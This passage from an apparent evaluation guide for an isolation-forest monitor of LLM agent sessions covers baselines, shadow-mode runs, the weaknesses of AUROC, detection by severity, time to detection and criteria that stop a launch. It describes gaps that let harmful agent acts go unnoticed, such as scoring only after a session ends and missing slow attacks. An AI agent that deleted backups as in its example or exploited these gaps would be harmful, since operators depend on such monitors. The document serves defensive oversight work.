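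The company should compare the forest with simpler methods at the same number of alerts a day. One is a threshold on a single feature chosen before the test, such as the number of hosts contacted. Another is Röchner and colleagues' count of extreme features. A third is a set of rules written by someone who has not seen the inserted incidents, which avoids the circularity in Hoang's study.

The company should also repeat the replay with about ten random seeds and report both the average and the worst result. If only five of ten forests catch an incident, detecting it in live use would depend largely on chance. Röchner and colleagues also recommend bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the incidents to see how much it varies. The company should resample whole incidents rather than individual sessions, because ten sessions from one attack are much less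 informative than ten separate attacks.

The company could also run its monitor on *MAADBench* (2026), a public benchmark for multi-agent systems that includes an isolation forest among its baselines. A good result there would not replace the replay.

### Running silently

The next step is to run the monitor on live traffic without sending alerts to the people who will handle them. Hoang's checklist for health providers includes this step, often called shadow mode, along with a tested way to switch the system off. Over four weeks, a few reviewers could read all the sessions that would have raised high alerts and a sample of the rest. If they find real damage, they should act on it.

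Running the monitor silently mainly tests the reviewers' workload. High-severity alerts from normal traffic should arrive at about the planned rate, and a much higher rate would suggest drift or a fault in the logs. Reviewers can also time their work and check how many false alarms a second-stage language model removes.

Measured rates can change a conclusion. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which draws on 2,823 live agent runs, reports that one measure of recovered detection fell from 82% to 43% when the researchers used measured rates in the calculation.

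A month with few alerts is weak evidence that the monitor missed few incidents. Harmful sessions are so rare that a random sample of unflagged sessions will probably contain none. The company therefore has to rely on the inserted incidents to estimate how many it misses.

### Why an excellent AUROC can mislead

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a normal session, but reviewers see only the highest-ranked sessions. Suppose two monitors rank the same 100,000 sessions, ten of which are harmful, and reviewers can read 120 alerts a day.

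Monitor A ranks all ten harmful sessions fairly high. They have 40, 90, 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,770 normal sessions ranked above them, respectively. The average is 1,000, or 1% of normal sessions, so the AUROC is 0.99. Only the two highest-ranked harmful sessions are in the top 120.

Monitor B ranks seven of the ten harmful sessions above every normal session and the other three in the middle of the normal sessions, with half of them ranked higher. Its AUROC is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/10, or 0.85.

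| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Harmful sessions in the top 120 | 2 | 7 |
| Precision at 120 alerts | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Average precision | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Monitor B is much more useful to these reviewers, although Monitor A would rank higher in most published comparisons by AUROC. The company should choose between methods by how many severe incidents each catches within the alert budget, and use AUROC only as a rough check that the scores are informative. Average precision is better than AUROC for very rare events, but it depends on the share of harmful sessions, so results from a test set with 25% attacks do not apply to live traffic.

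### Detection by severity class

A single detection rate can hide failures on the incidents that matter most. The company should count the inserted incidents by the class each one received, as in this invented result.

| Severity of the incident | High alert | Medium alert | Low alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (40) | 22 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Moderate (40) | 6 | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Minor (40) | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |

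The monitor flagged 82 of the 120 incidents (68%), but only 22 of the 40 severe ones (55%) would have brought the on-call engineer within 15 minutes. Reviewers read only a small sample of low alerts, so the two severe incidents classed as low would probably go unread.

The company should also count incidents separately from sessions. If 700 sessions take part in one attack and the monitor flags 600 of them, it has caught one incident, and counting these as 600 correct alerts would make precision look far too high. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a study of supercomputer monitoring, groups alerts into episodes for this reason. It counts an episode as correct if the episode overlaps the period from 60 minutes before a known fault to 30 minutes after it.

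Matching alerts to incidents by time alone would be too lenient for an agent service, because unrelated alerts could count as detections. For a 30-minute incident, the matching period would last two hours. If ten unrelated alerts arrived at random times each day, there would be a 58% chance that at least one fell within that period. The company should match by session or customer instead.

### Time to detection

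Time to detection runs from the harmful act until a person starts to deal with it. Suppose an agent deletes a backup 40 minutes into a nine-hour migration. The forest scores a session only after it ends, which is 500 minutes after the deletion. If logging and scoring take five minutes and the engineer responds in 15, meeting the 15-minute target, time to detection is still 520 minutes, or more than eight and a half hours.

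Scoring long sessions every hour would shorten the delay. The operator would then have to compare each unfinished session with reference records that cover the same length of time, or the first hour of every migration would look like an unusually short session. A rule that checks for deleted backups can raise an alert immediately.

The company should report the median and a high percentile of detection time for each severity grade, and count missed incidents as never detected. If it leaves out missed incidents, a monitor that misses every slow attack can look faster than one that eventually catches those attacks. In the invented results, eight of the 40 severe incidents raised no alert, so the 90th percentile for that grade would be "never".

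Where an incident falls in a session also affects whether a monitor detects it. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, one detector caught 38% of failures in one set of runs and 57% in another, with the same allowance for false alarms. Half the failing runs in the first set had four or fewer steps left after the failure began, compared with eight or fewer in the second. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the detector caught 53% and 56%. The company should therefore compare monitors on incidents that leave similar numbers of steps in the session.

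### Results that should stop a launch

The company should set its limits before the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the example company, any of these results should stop the launch until someone has fixed the cause:

- At the same number of alerts, the forest catches no more severe incidents than the rules or the single-feature threshold. The company should then launch the simpler method.
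- A session with a listed act, such as deleting backups, fails to raise a high alert.
- With the worst of the ten seeds, fewer than half the severe incidents raise a high alert.
- The forest flags harmless control sessions about as often as staged incidents.
- During the silent run, high alerts arrive faster than the engineer on call could investigate them.
- Most severe incidents reach a person only after the damage has become irreversible.
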